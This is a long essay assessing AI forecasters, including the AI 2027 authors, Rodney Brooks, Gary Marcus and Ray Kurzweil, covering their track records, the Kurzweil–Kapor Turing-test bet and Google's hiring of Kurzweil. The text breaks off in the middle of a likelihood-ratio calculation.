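| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China's government merges the country's AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it by August |
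| Gap between the best Chinese and American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, 2026 | $55 billion | At least $50 billion by July |

The last outcome follows because OpenAI and Anthropic earned $100 billion between them, and the larger company must have earned at least half of that.

The survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025 provides a rough baseline for *AI 2027*. Respondents expected a score of 88% on the programming test by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. *AI 2027* also predicted too high a score, and was about as accurate as these well-informed respondents. It was more accurate on revenue, where its forecast for OpenAI was only 10% too low, while respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

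Grading your own forecasts invites leniency, as Kurzweil's 86% shows. The self-assessment of *AI 2027* was stricter. It included a spreadsheet of verdicts and an admission that some statements had been easy, such as a description of how companies train models that was already true when it was written. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all fifteen equally would have given 75%, but the self-assessment averaged them by category, which gave a lower figure.

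*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published around August, raised the estimated speed to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from dropping old predictions, such as the failed one about SWE-bench. The update called the scenario's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. The biggest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI.

They also predicted that AI would make AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which looks surprisingly accurate. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was also about double, though it measured improvement in the models rather than the speed of research. Their forecast for task length will probably prove too high. They expected AI to complete three-week software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR's best measurement in the spring was 3.1 hours. Reaching three working weeks from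 there would take more than five doublings in about eight months.

### titotal's critique of the timeline model

The authors backed up their dates with a mathematical model, which a physicist writing as titotal criticized at length in June 2025. The model extrapolated METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. In many of its runs, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is:

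T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

With a first doubling of five months, the model has AI completing tasks of unlimited length in 50 months, whatever length it started from. If AI needs ten more doublings to automate programming, the model gives 33 months. If AI could currently complete only tasks a thousandth as long, it would need twenty doublings, but the model would add only 11 months, for a total of 44. With a constant doubling time of five months, the same change would add 50 months. titotal argued that the authors had little evidence for such a curve, and that their assumption about its shape largely determined the date. titotal also found that a graph the authors had shared did not match their model.

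Lifland replied that titotal had found real errors, and the authors corrected some of them. But he defended an accelerating curve, arguing that an AI able to do anything a person can could handle tasks of any length, so the trend must eventually bend upwards. He also rejected titotal's advice not to base major decisions on such models, saying that people have to plan on some estimate.

Lifland's argument gives a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it doesn't show that it had already started or that 10% was the right figure. The mistaken graph also mattered, because when the authors graded their forecast of task length, real progress was 104% as fast as in a typical fast run of the model but only 66% as fast as in the graph. By August 2026 they had conceded much of titotal's case, writing that forecasting from task length alone had "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree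 so much about how far the trend should accelerate.

### How the authors changed their dates

Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had a median of 2027 for AGI when he started writing it. By publication his median was 2028, a year later than in the scenario. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, while the model gave December 2028. He had added time for undiscovered mistakes, which was wise because titotal later found some.

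The authors now forecast when an AI company will have an "automated coder", meaning that it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. After news articles about the group's earlier shift to later dates, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct what they saw as misunderstandings, and described their changes as gradual.

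Their newest method estimates how much AI speeds up programming. The authors subtract 1 from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times, the doubling time at 5 months and the level needed for an automated coder at 20 times:

log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives about May 2028, but the starting value is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated a 4-times speed-up in an April survey. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 moves the date to about spring 2030.

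Kokotajlo was struck that this method gave him nearly the same date as two others, one based on revenue and one on task length. The agreement is only modest evidence, since he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The update gives probabilities that graders can use. Halstead, for example, puts the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. However, the authors now state that all their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. If a government slows development and a predicted date passes, graders will have to decide whether the forecast was wrong or its condition was never met.

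### Rodney Brooks's predictions

Brooks co-founded iRobot, which has put about 55 million cleaning robots in homes. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review it every year until 2050. He predicted that most of the developments on the list would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Brooks (2026) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that he was estimating how fast research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change each move. He thinks people often go wrong by assuming that they all move at the same speed.

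This approach worked very well for physical products. Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, Google's driverless-taxi company, had reached five cities by the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. People called Brooks a pessimist when he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He also correctly predicted that no robot would soon be able to help elderly people wash and get out of bed, or carry a parcel from a van into a house.

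Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions are easier to get right than Kurzweil's, because they succeed whenever nothing happens. His caution still showed real knowledge, because he was disagreeing with people who had better access to the technology, and their predictions did worse. He collected twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true.

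He is less strict about one prediction that seems to have failed. He wrote that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point in a major city before 2032. By his own account, Waymo offered something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years before that date. He doesn't accept that the prediction failed, because Waymo's staff can give the cars instructions remotely when they get stuck, and because the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop.

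Brooks has a point about the remote staff. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked junctions in San Francisco while waiting for people to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. But in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) allows remote help when he judges the prediction about 50 cities, where it doesn't change the result. Applying the same rule to both predictions would give him one success and one failure. He also marked seven predictions as settled before their dates. Kurzweil similarly gave himself credit for things he expected to happen soon, though Brooks's early verdicts look much safer.

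His predictions about AI itself are harder to mark as correct. He expected researchers to agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and that it would build on work already published. He now counts large language models as that next big thing, since they became famous in 2023 and rely on a paper from 2017. Asked whether he saw them coming, he answers "No and yes." The timing fits, but language models are a form of deep learning, so a strict grader would mark the prediction wrong. He also expected a conversational assistant with long-term memory by 2025 and judges that he was too optimistic, though a lenient grader might mark that prediction correct because ChatGPT can remember information from earlier conversations.

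Brooks's 2018 list contains no predictions about AI writing software or proving theorems. His success in predicting the progress of cars and robots is therefore good evidence about how long physical products take to spread, but almost none about how fast AI improves at work done on a computer.

### Gary Marcus's predictions and bets

Marcus has argued for years that large neural networks can't become generally intelligent without other methods. His March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" is hard to score because it made no dated predictions, but ChatGPT, reasoning models and AI solutions to famous mathematical problems all followed within five years.

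The best test of Marcus's predictions is his bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* in December 2024. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. Four are tasks that ordinary adults can do, such as following the plot of a new film. Two require an expert, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases. The other four are writing a Pulitzer-quality book, writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, making a Nobel-quality discovery and converting published proofs into a form that computers can check. Even if AI can do the six easier tasks, it must also do at least two of these four for Brundage to win.

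If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000. At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20/22, or 91%, while it favours Marcus if his own chance is above 9%. The bet therefore shows how confident Brundage was, but Marcus could have accepted it without being confident of winning. The forecasting website Metaculus put Marcus's chance at 83% in early 2025, in its question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

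Marcus wrote in September 2026 that the number of tasks AI had solved was still "approximately zero". That is hard to accept, because OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem the same month, and the panel that will decide the outcome could reasonably treat it as a discovery of the required quality. Under the rules, the panel also considers whether a task is feasible at a modest cost, suggested as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. Marcus may still win because the literary tasks are so demanding.

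Marcus's yearly scores for his own predictions need the same scrutiny as Kurzweil's. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, or 94%, the same as Kurzweil's first score for himself. Marcus was right that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2025, but most forecasters would have agreed. Other verdicts, such as calling GPT-5 "underwhelming", are matters of opinion.

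He predicted that in 2026 home robots would remain mostly demonstrations, which fits what Brooks reports, and that a political backlash against AI would grow, which it did. He also said that 2025 would be known as the peak of the AI bubble. That looks wrong so far, since leading AI companies' revenue roughly tripled in the first seven months of 2026.

Scoring yes-or-no predictions one year at a time favours sceptics. Someone who predicted every January from 1958 to 1997 that a computer would not beat the world chess champion that year would have been right more than 97% of the time, missing only in 1997, but would have had no idea when it would happen. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau, an AI enthusiast, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. It marks the prediction false, and a sceptic who gave it no chance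 would have had a perfect Brier score on that question. But an OpenAI system solved one nine months after McLau's deadline, so McLau was much closer than most of the AI researchers surveyed in 2024.

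## How much credit Kurzweil's 2029 prediction earns

Kurzweil's best-known deadline, 2029 for human-level AI, is three years away. Many people who used to find that date absurdly early now think it reasonable, and some expect human-level AI sooner. Whether he is right will depend partly on which version of the milestone a grader uses. Even a clear success would not settle how much more to trust his other predictions.

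### What he predicted in 1999, 2005 and 2024

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has computers in 2029 routinely passing apparently valid forms of the Turing test, while people still argue about whether machines equal human intelligence in all its variety. This is his mildest version, and it already comes close to describing 2026. The book also made predictions for 2029 that are easier to check:

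| Prediction for 2029 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computers have read all available human literature and learn on their own | Close for text, though people still direct most of the training |
| $1,000 (in 1999 money) buys the computing capacity of about 1,000 human brains | Short by a factor of about 12,000, by his own figure for the brain |
| Almost nobody works in manufacturing, farming or transport | Farming alone employs about a quarter of the world's workers |

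The 2005 version of the prediction is more demanding. AI Impacts quotes Kurzweil as expecting computers to have the hardware and software "to fully emulate human intelligence" by the end of the 2020s. Passing the Turing test would then indicate intelligence indistinguishable from a biological human's.

By 2024 he had raised the standard again. Besides making the claims in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he told *The Observer* that by 2029 AI would match the most skilled people in most respects, though a few abilities, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays, might take a few years longer. He also defined AGI as AI that can do everything any human can do, only better, and predicted it for 2029. These predictions conflict, because an AI that can't yet write an Oscar-winning screenplay isn't AGI by his definition.

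### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

The bet is the only version of the prediction with rules that both sides accepted in advance. In 2002 Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, made it the first wager on its Long Bets site. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

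Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the procedure. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, so a single trial takes 24 hours of questioning. The computer then has to do two things:

- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human
- get a median rank for humanness at least as high as those of two of the three people

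Even a perfect imitator would often fail the second condition. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would still fail the ranking in about 44% of trials, because it has to rank at least as high as most of the real people, not just be mistaken for one.

Other rules help Kurzweil. He needs only one pass before the end of 2029, and he can call an early session if he finds the money for it. The judges don't have to be AI experts. Each session has at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a neutral third member would have to settle any dispute over this.

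Kurzweil has already rejected one doubtful claim that a program passed the Turing test. In 2014 the organizers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed by fooling a third of the judges in five-minute conversations. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil tried the program, found it lacking and posted the transcript. He said he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass, as he had since 1990. He judged this claim much more strictly than he graded his own predictions for 2009.

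### Recent Turing tests

Claims that an AI has passed the Turing test are no longer so dubious. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators chat with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes and then decide which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. After about a thousand games, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had persuaded interrogators that it was the human 73% of the time. A rate of 50% would have meant they couldn't tell the difference, so they found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the real people.

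GPT-4.5 did this well only when told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When the researchers told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human, its score fell to 36%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, so interrogators could usually spot a weak program but fairly often made mistakes.

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen (2026) added a 15-minute version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. GPT-5 scored 59% and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 scored 56%. Tripling the time didn't expose the machines, which is a good sign for Kurzweil. But his bet gives each judge two hours with each candidate, eight times as long, and the judges would have good reason to prepare. Most of the interrogators in the five-minute games made small talk, and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate interrogators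 typed something strange or ordered the AI to ignore its instructions. A judge with eight hours of interviews to fill would surely try both. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests might be harder to pass if they lasted an hour or more, or used expert interrogators.

The studies do weaken Kapor's reasoning. In an essay for the bet, he argued that people learn mainly through physical and emotional experience, and that a machine would struggle to imitate what it had never lived through. Yet questions about human experiences were among the least effective in the study at identifying the machine. The researchers think this is because the models' training text contains so many descriptions of experiences such as being in love.

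They also weaken the link Kurzweil drew between passing the test and intelligence. He expected a machine to pass only when AI was far ahead of people in most fields, but GPT-4.5 beat real people in a short test in early 2025, when AI could do only a small part of most jobs. Benjamin Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Kurzweil could therefore win the bet even if AI still falls short of what he predicted in 2024.

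Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is still open. In September 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Their median date for an AI to pass a long Turing test with well-informed, adversarial judges was April 2029, shortly before the bet's deadline.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI's best results now exceed what almost any person could do. In September, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long, in a language that lets computers check every step. Williams (2026) reports in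 *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed a day later that the steps were valid.

The results on ordinary office work are much less impressive. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) test models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grade the models by the standard they expect of colleagues. None of the six models in the November round met that standard on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

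Epoch is one small organization, and its standard may be higher than most employers'. Still, this is better evidence about Kurzweil's 2024 prediction than a mathematical proof, because matching skilled people "in most respects" includes knowing which result matters and when a draft isn't good enough. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies how people use AI at work, reaches a verdict in between. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" that. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs.

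Informed people disagree about how quickly the remaining gaps will close. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. AI went from failing at school competitions to solving famous problems in about two years. Patel thinks AI research suits it even better, because AI companies mostly want methods that work, which they can test by running them, while mathematicians also want new concepts. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

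The weak point is the step from AI research to everything else. Faster research doesn't guarantee an AI that can learn a job as an employee does, over months and from vague feedback. One reader who uses AI at work all day told Patel that the essay didn't match what he was seeing. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. The prediction depends on automated researchers fixing that problem within about three years.

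Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that they will. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation. He disagrees with people who expect it sooner mainly about whether AI can improve itself rapidly with roughly fixed computing power and data. He puts the chance of that at 10 to 20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Even so, Erdil expects that by the end of next year AI will beat any game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

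Erdil's date is compatible with some of Kurzweil's predictions, because a computer could pass the bet's test in 2029 even if full automation took another eleven years. The 1999 version of the prediction looks likely to come true, and the bet looks winnable. The 2024 version could easily fail, since it requires AI to match the most skilled people across most kinds of work within three years.

### What one close date is worth

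If human-level AI arrives close to 2029, how much credit Kurzweil earns as a forecaster depends on the likelihood ratio. This is how much more probable an accurate prediction is if he is skilled at predicting when AI will reach human level than if he isn't.

Someone who picked a year at random from a century would have a 5% chance of landing within two years of the right one. If a skilled forecaster would do so half the time, the likelihood ratio is 50/5, or 10. A reader who had given Kurzweil a 10% chance of being skilled, which is odds of 1 to 9, should then move to odds of 10 to 9, or 53%, a big change for one prediction to cause.

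The result is very different if nobody named the forecaster in advance. Among 20 guessers, the chance that at least one lands close is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If one of the 20 is skilled, the chance that somebody gets it right rises only from 64% to 81%. After any surprising event, a journalist can find somebody who predicted it, but the likelihood ratio here is only 81/64, or about 1.3, so a correct prediction from somebody in the group is weak evidence that anyone in it had skill.

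Kurzweil fits the first case. He published the date in 1999, bet on it in 2002 and was famous for it by 2005, long before anyone could have chosen him for being right. He also kept to it when most specialists thought it far too early. As late as 2016, AI researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2061.

But 5% is probably too low for a guesser's chance. People who published dates in the 1990s didn't spread them evenly over a century, and a generous grader might allow Kurzweil more than two years either way. The table keeps the other assumptions and changes only the guesser's chance:

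| How a guesser might land close | Chance | Likelihood ratio | Chance that Kurzweil is skilled, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any year in a century, within two years | 5% | 10 | 53% |
| Any year from 2010 to 2049, within two years | 12.5% | 4 | 31% |
| Any year from 2010 to 2049, within a ten-year window | 25% | 2 | 18% |

Kurzweil thinks a pass in 2033 would vindicate him, so the last row is close to the leeway he sometimes wants. With that much leeway, even a success should change a reader's mind only a little.

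If human-level AI arrives on time, Kurzweil would also share the credit with Vinge and Moravec, who predicted similar dates from the same growth in computing power. Its arrival would be stronger evidence for that shared premise than for any special talent of Kurzweil's. He would still deserve credit for committing to a single year and a public test.

### Why a correct extreme forecast can be a bad sign

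Research on economic forecasters gives another reason for caution. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can indicate poor judgement. They derive this from a mathematical model and support it with two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. According to Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, the surveyed economists whose forecasts of interest rates and inflation stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Those whose contrarian forecasts came true once or twice gained a reputation for wisdom, although they were wrong more often than not.

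If the market crashes once in 50 quarters, a cautious forecaster who never predicts a crash makes one mistake. A reckless forecaster who predicts crashes in ten random quarters has a 20% chance of catching the real one. If that happens, the reckless forecaster becomes famous despite nine false alarms. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme forecasts, and are therefore over-represented among those who get one right.

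Kurzweil's record partly fits this pattern. He expects rapid change in almost every technology he writes about, so he will be right wherever change is rapid. Volunteers marked only 24% of his predictions for 2019 as right, and his forecasts about lifespan and virtual reality failed badly. A reader who saw only his success in AI would think much too highly of his judgement.

The comparison is limited because the economists made new forecasts every quarter, which gave them many chances to get lucky, while Kurzweil has kept one date for AI for 27 years. The finding is a good reason not to treat him as a reliable guide to technology in general, but a weaker reason to dismiss his view of AI, which he had thought about far more than medicine.

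### Whether he was right for his own reasons

A correct date is much more useful to readers when the forecaster reached it by a sound argument, because they can reuse an argument that has been shown to work.

Kurzweil was right that computing power would matter enormously, as the success of deep learning has shown. He also expected computers to learn from examples and to read what people had written, which is roughly how language models are trained.

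Kurzweil was wrong about where the software would come from. He argued that he would win the bet because scientists would reverse-engineer the human brain and build programs that think in the same way. Developers instead trained general-purpose neural networks on data, and neuroscientists could not have supplied the design on his schedule anyway. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

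If AI reaches the human level in 2029, two large errors in Kurzweil's forecast will have roughly cancelled out, because computing got cheaper more slowly than he expected and developers found an easier route to the software than he expected. That outcome would support the general idea that more computation brings more capable AI, but not the calculation that produced the year.

This matters for his other dates, because they depend on different parts of the argument. His 2045 singularity requires devices that connect human brains to computers, and building those requires the detailed knowledge of the brain that AI developers managed without. He also predicted that lifespans would reach 120 years in 2029. Kurzweil can reply that human-level AI will do the medical research and make up for lost time. Perhaps it will, but anyone could make that argument once such an AI exists, and predicting its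 arrival correctly wouldn't make Kurzweil's estimate of how long the cures will take more reliable.

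## What it shows when an AI company hires a forecaster

A company can hire a forecaster without believing the forecast, but some people give Kurzweil's 2029 date extra credit because Google hired him. The opinion of Google's AI researchers on his forecast would be worth having, because in 2012 they included some of the best in the world and could see work that outsiders couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic have since employed well-known forecasters too, and people draw similar conclusions from who joined and who left.

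### How Kurzweil came to Google

Kurzweil himself announced on Friday, December 14, 2012, that he was joining Google. AFP's *Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google* (2012) reports that he would start as a director of engineering the following Monday. In his announcement, Kurzweil treated Google as proof of his foresight, writing that people had called him unrealistic in 1999 for predicting self-driving cars and phones that could answer questions, and that Google now had both. Google had not yet commented when Smith covered the story for the website TechRadar in *Futurist Raymond Kurzweil joins Google*.

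Kurzweil says the job grew out of a conversation in July 2012 with Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then chief executive, about Kurzweil's next book, *How to Create a Mind*. Kurzweil wanted Page to invest in a company that would develop the book's ideas, but Page persuaded him to develop them at Google, which had far more data and computing power. They agreed on a one-sentence brief, to bring natural language understanding to Google. This means getting computers to work out what ordinary speech and writing mean, whereas a simple search engine only matches keywords.

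The book describes the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognizers. The lowest ones detect things like the strokes of a letter, and higher ones combine the strokes into letters, words and eventually ideas. Kurzweil proposed building software the same way. So the book that led to the job was about making machines understand language. The dates 2029 and 2045 came from his earlier books.

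Ray Kurzweil was one of many directors of engineering at Google, and he led one research team. Some of the coverage made the job sound bigger. Popular Science's *Google Hires Ray Kurzweil To Head Its Engineering Lab* described him as in charge of turning Google's most futuristic ideas into consumer products.

### Four explanations for the hire

The most excited commentators thought Google was endorsing the singularity by hiring Ray Kurzweil. PhoneArena's headline, *Ray Kurzweil joins Google, the Singularity really must be close*, treats the hire as a sign of the singularity's timing, perhaps jokingly. Robohub's *Roadmap for creating Singooglarity?* (2013) suggested that Kurzweil's books might serve as roadmaps for superintelligent Google services. Popular Science also opened by declaring the singularity nearer, but then mentioned that Technology Review had wondered whether the hire meant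 the singularity was dead. The hire probably wasn't strong evidence for either conclusion, since journalists could draw both from it.

Kurzweil himself described a language engineer's job. In an interview the next month, *Q&A* (2013), he said search would be more powerful if the computer understood the question and had read, "at least on some level," the billions of pages it was searching. Search Engine Land's *Ray Kurzweil's Job At Google* quotes him telling *The Guardian* in 2014 that he wanted to go beyond Watson, the IBM program that had beaten *Jeopardy!* quiz champions. He said that if Watson read that John had sold his red Volvo to Mary, it wouldn't understand that the car now belonged to her. He wanted Google's computers to make such inferences across tens of billions of pages and then discuss them with users. By this account, Google's decision to hire him was fairly ordinary, given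 his earlier work on reading machines and speech recognition.

A third group suspected that Google wanted a famous name. In *Bloomberg Businessweek*, Ashlee Vance compared Kurzweil with two earlier celebrity hires, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the economist Hal Varian. Cerf often appeared at events as Google's "evangelist". Varian, however, also helped design the auctions through which Google sells advertising, so the comparison doesn't show that Kurzweil's job had no real work in it.

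Vance's article also contains the best evidence that hiring Kurzweil was Page's personal choice. Page had given more than $250,000 to help start Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded and which taught entrepreneurs about new technology in ten-week courses. As early as 2004, Page had imagined a phone that would whisper answers into its owner's ear. He clearly liked Kurzweil's way of thinking, but he could have liked the idea of machines that extend the mind without having any opinion about Kurzweil's forecast for 2029.

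Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, who had co-written the standard AI textbook, told AFP that Google appreciated Kurzweil's "ambitious, long-term thinking" and expected his approach to problems to be valuable. Norvig praised Kurzweil's reading machine for the blind and gave no opinion on the singularity. He was about to become Kurzweil's colleague, so he was unlikely to criticize him publicly. Gary Marcus, who had no such reason to hold back, had reviewed *How to Create a Mind* for *The New Yorker* a month earlier. He objected that engineers had already built many hierarchical pattern recognizers and that none worked very well. He was right that the idea was old, but deep learning, which also builds complex patterns from simple ones, was just starting to work very well.

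Readers argued about the hire on several forums. Their comments suggest the range of opinion but don't represent the public, since most commenters followed technology closely and had strong enough views to post. *Ray Kurzweil joins Google* (dumitrue, 2012), a link posted on the day of the announcement, drew 163 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One commenter thought Kurzweil's interesting work was long past, and so couldn't see the hire working out unless Google just wanted "a famous figurehead". Another replied with a list of things computers did that had first seemed magical in childhood, such as reading print aloud or sounding like a piano, and noted that Kurzweil had been involved in all of them.

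The Hacker News thread soon turned into an argument about Kurzweil's predictions. One admirer considered them almost perfect, but a critic checked fifteen of those for 2009 and found that several had failed and many had already been true in 1999. Macintosh computers, for example, had been taking spoken commands for six years by then. The admirer also named Page as one of the people best qualified to judge Kurzweil's ideas, which is circular if the question is whether Page judged them well.

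Other reactions were more playful. The summary on Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Joins Google As Director of Engineering* presented "machine learning and language processing" as another way to say "quickening the singularity", and the top comment was "SkyNet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. A reader of the mathematics blog mathbabe (2013) compared the appointment to a science-fiction story that ends badly, and doubted that the singularity would last, having lived through exponential progress in particle physics that stopped in 1973. On another forum, a commenter wondered whether Kurzweil was responsible for an improvement in Google's voice transcription, decided that he probably wasn't, and later withdrew the comment.

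### What Kurzweil's team did

Kurzweil's best-documented product is a new version of Smart Reply, the feature that offers short ready-made replies to emails. Strope and Kurzweil (2017), in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, explain that the original version read each message and composed a reply word by word, which took a lot of computing. Their version turned the message, its subject line and each possible reply into lists of numbers, and a neural network scored how well they matched. The network had learned from both matching and mismatched pairs of messages and replies. It had two levels, a hierarchy they said was inspired by how people understand language, as in Kurzweil's book.

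The new version needed less computing and offered more usable suggestions. Strope and Kurzweil also report that about 12% of replies sent from Google's Inbox app on phones used Smart Reply, but that figure is for the earlier version.

In 2018 the team published the Universal Sentence Encoder, which converts a sentence into 512 numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Google let other programmers use it for free, and many did. The team also used this kind of technology in Talk to Books, an experimental website where people could type a question and get back passages from more than 100,000 books. The program found relevant passages even when they shared no keywords with the question, which partly fulfilled the plan Kurzweil had described in 2014. But it could only retrieve existing sentences, so it couldn't hold the conversation he had promised.

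Google eventually built computers that read most of the web and discuss it with users. Kurzweil co-wrote a 2022 paper with several dozen others on LaMDA, the dialogue model behind Google's first public chatbot. However, the most important ideas came from other people at the company. In 2017, eight Google researchers, not including Kurzweil, developed the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

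This history fits the explanation that Google hired Kurzweil as a language engineer much better than the idea that it endorsed the singularity. A company that expected human-level AI by 2029, and credited Kurzweil with working out the date, would have had reason to put him in charge of more than email replies.

In the fourteen months after Kurzweil arrived, Google made much bigger commitments to AI than hiring him. In March 2013 it bought a three-person company from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, reportedly for $44 million. Late that year it bought eight robotics companies, and then it bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose stated goal was general intelligence, for a reported $400 million or more. *The Observer*, in a passage that beSpacific reprinted, said some people regarded Kurzweil as a visionary and others as a "narcissistic crackpot". It argued that Google's "unprecedented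 shopping spree" put his appointment into context.

The purchases are better evidence than Kurzweil's job that Google expected AI to be valuable, because they cost much more. But they don't show when Google expected human-level AI to arrive. Google could have made a good profit on Hinton's company from better image search and speech recognition alone. Big purchases can also be mistakes. Google sold Boston Dynamics, the most famous of the robotics companies, in 2017.

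The evidence for the publicity explanation is mixed. A company that hires someone for his fame would normally announce the hire itself, but Google let Kurzweil do it. By 2024 his title had changed to "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary", according to a speaker biography from MIT Technology Review, and "visionary" is hard to read as a description of engineering work. He was 76 by then, and fame may explain that title better than it explains why Google hired him at 64.

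Kurzweil says Page made him the offer, which is direct evidence that Page's personal enthusiasm mattered. It can't have been the only reason Kurzweil stayed, because he remained after Page gave up running Google in 2015 and its parent company in 2019. Most likely, Page admired Kurzweil and his new book, and hired him to work on a problem that Google needed to solve.

### How far a hire supports a date

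When an AI company hires a forecaster, the hire is evidence of what the company believed, and the company's belief is evidence of when AI will arrive. The hire supports the forecast only to the extent that the company would have been less likely to hire the person if it had disbelieved the predicted date. A likelihood ratio can measure this difference.

Suppose a company has a 40% chance of believing in 2029 if the date is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. This is generous, since it assumes that researchers in 2012 could see something useful about a date seventeen years away. Suppose also that the company would hire the forecaster 30% of the time if it believed the date and 20% of the time if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then:

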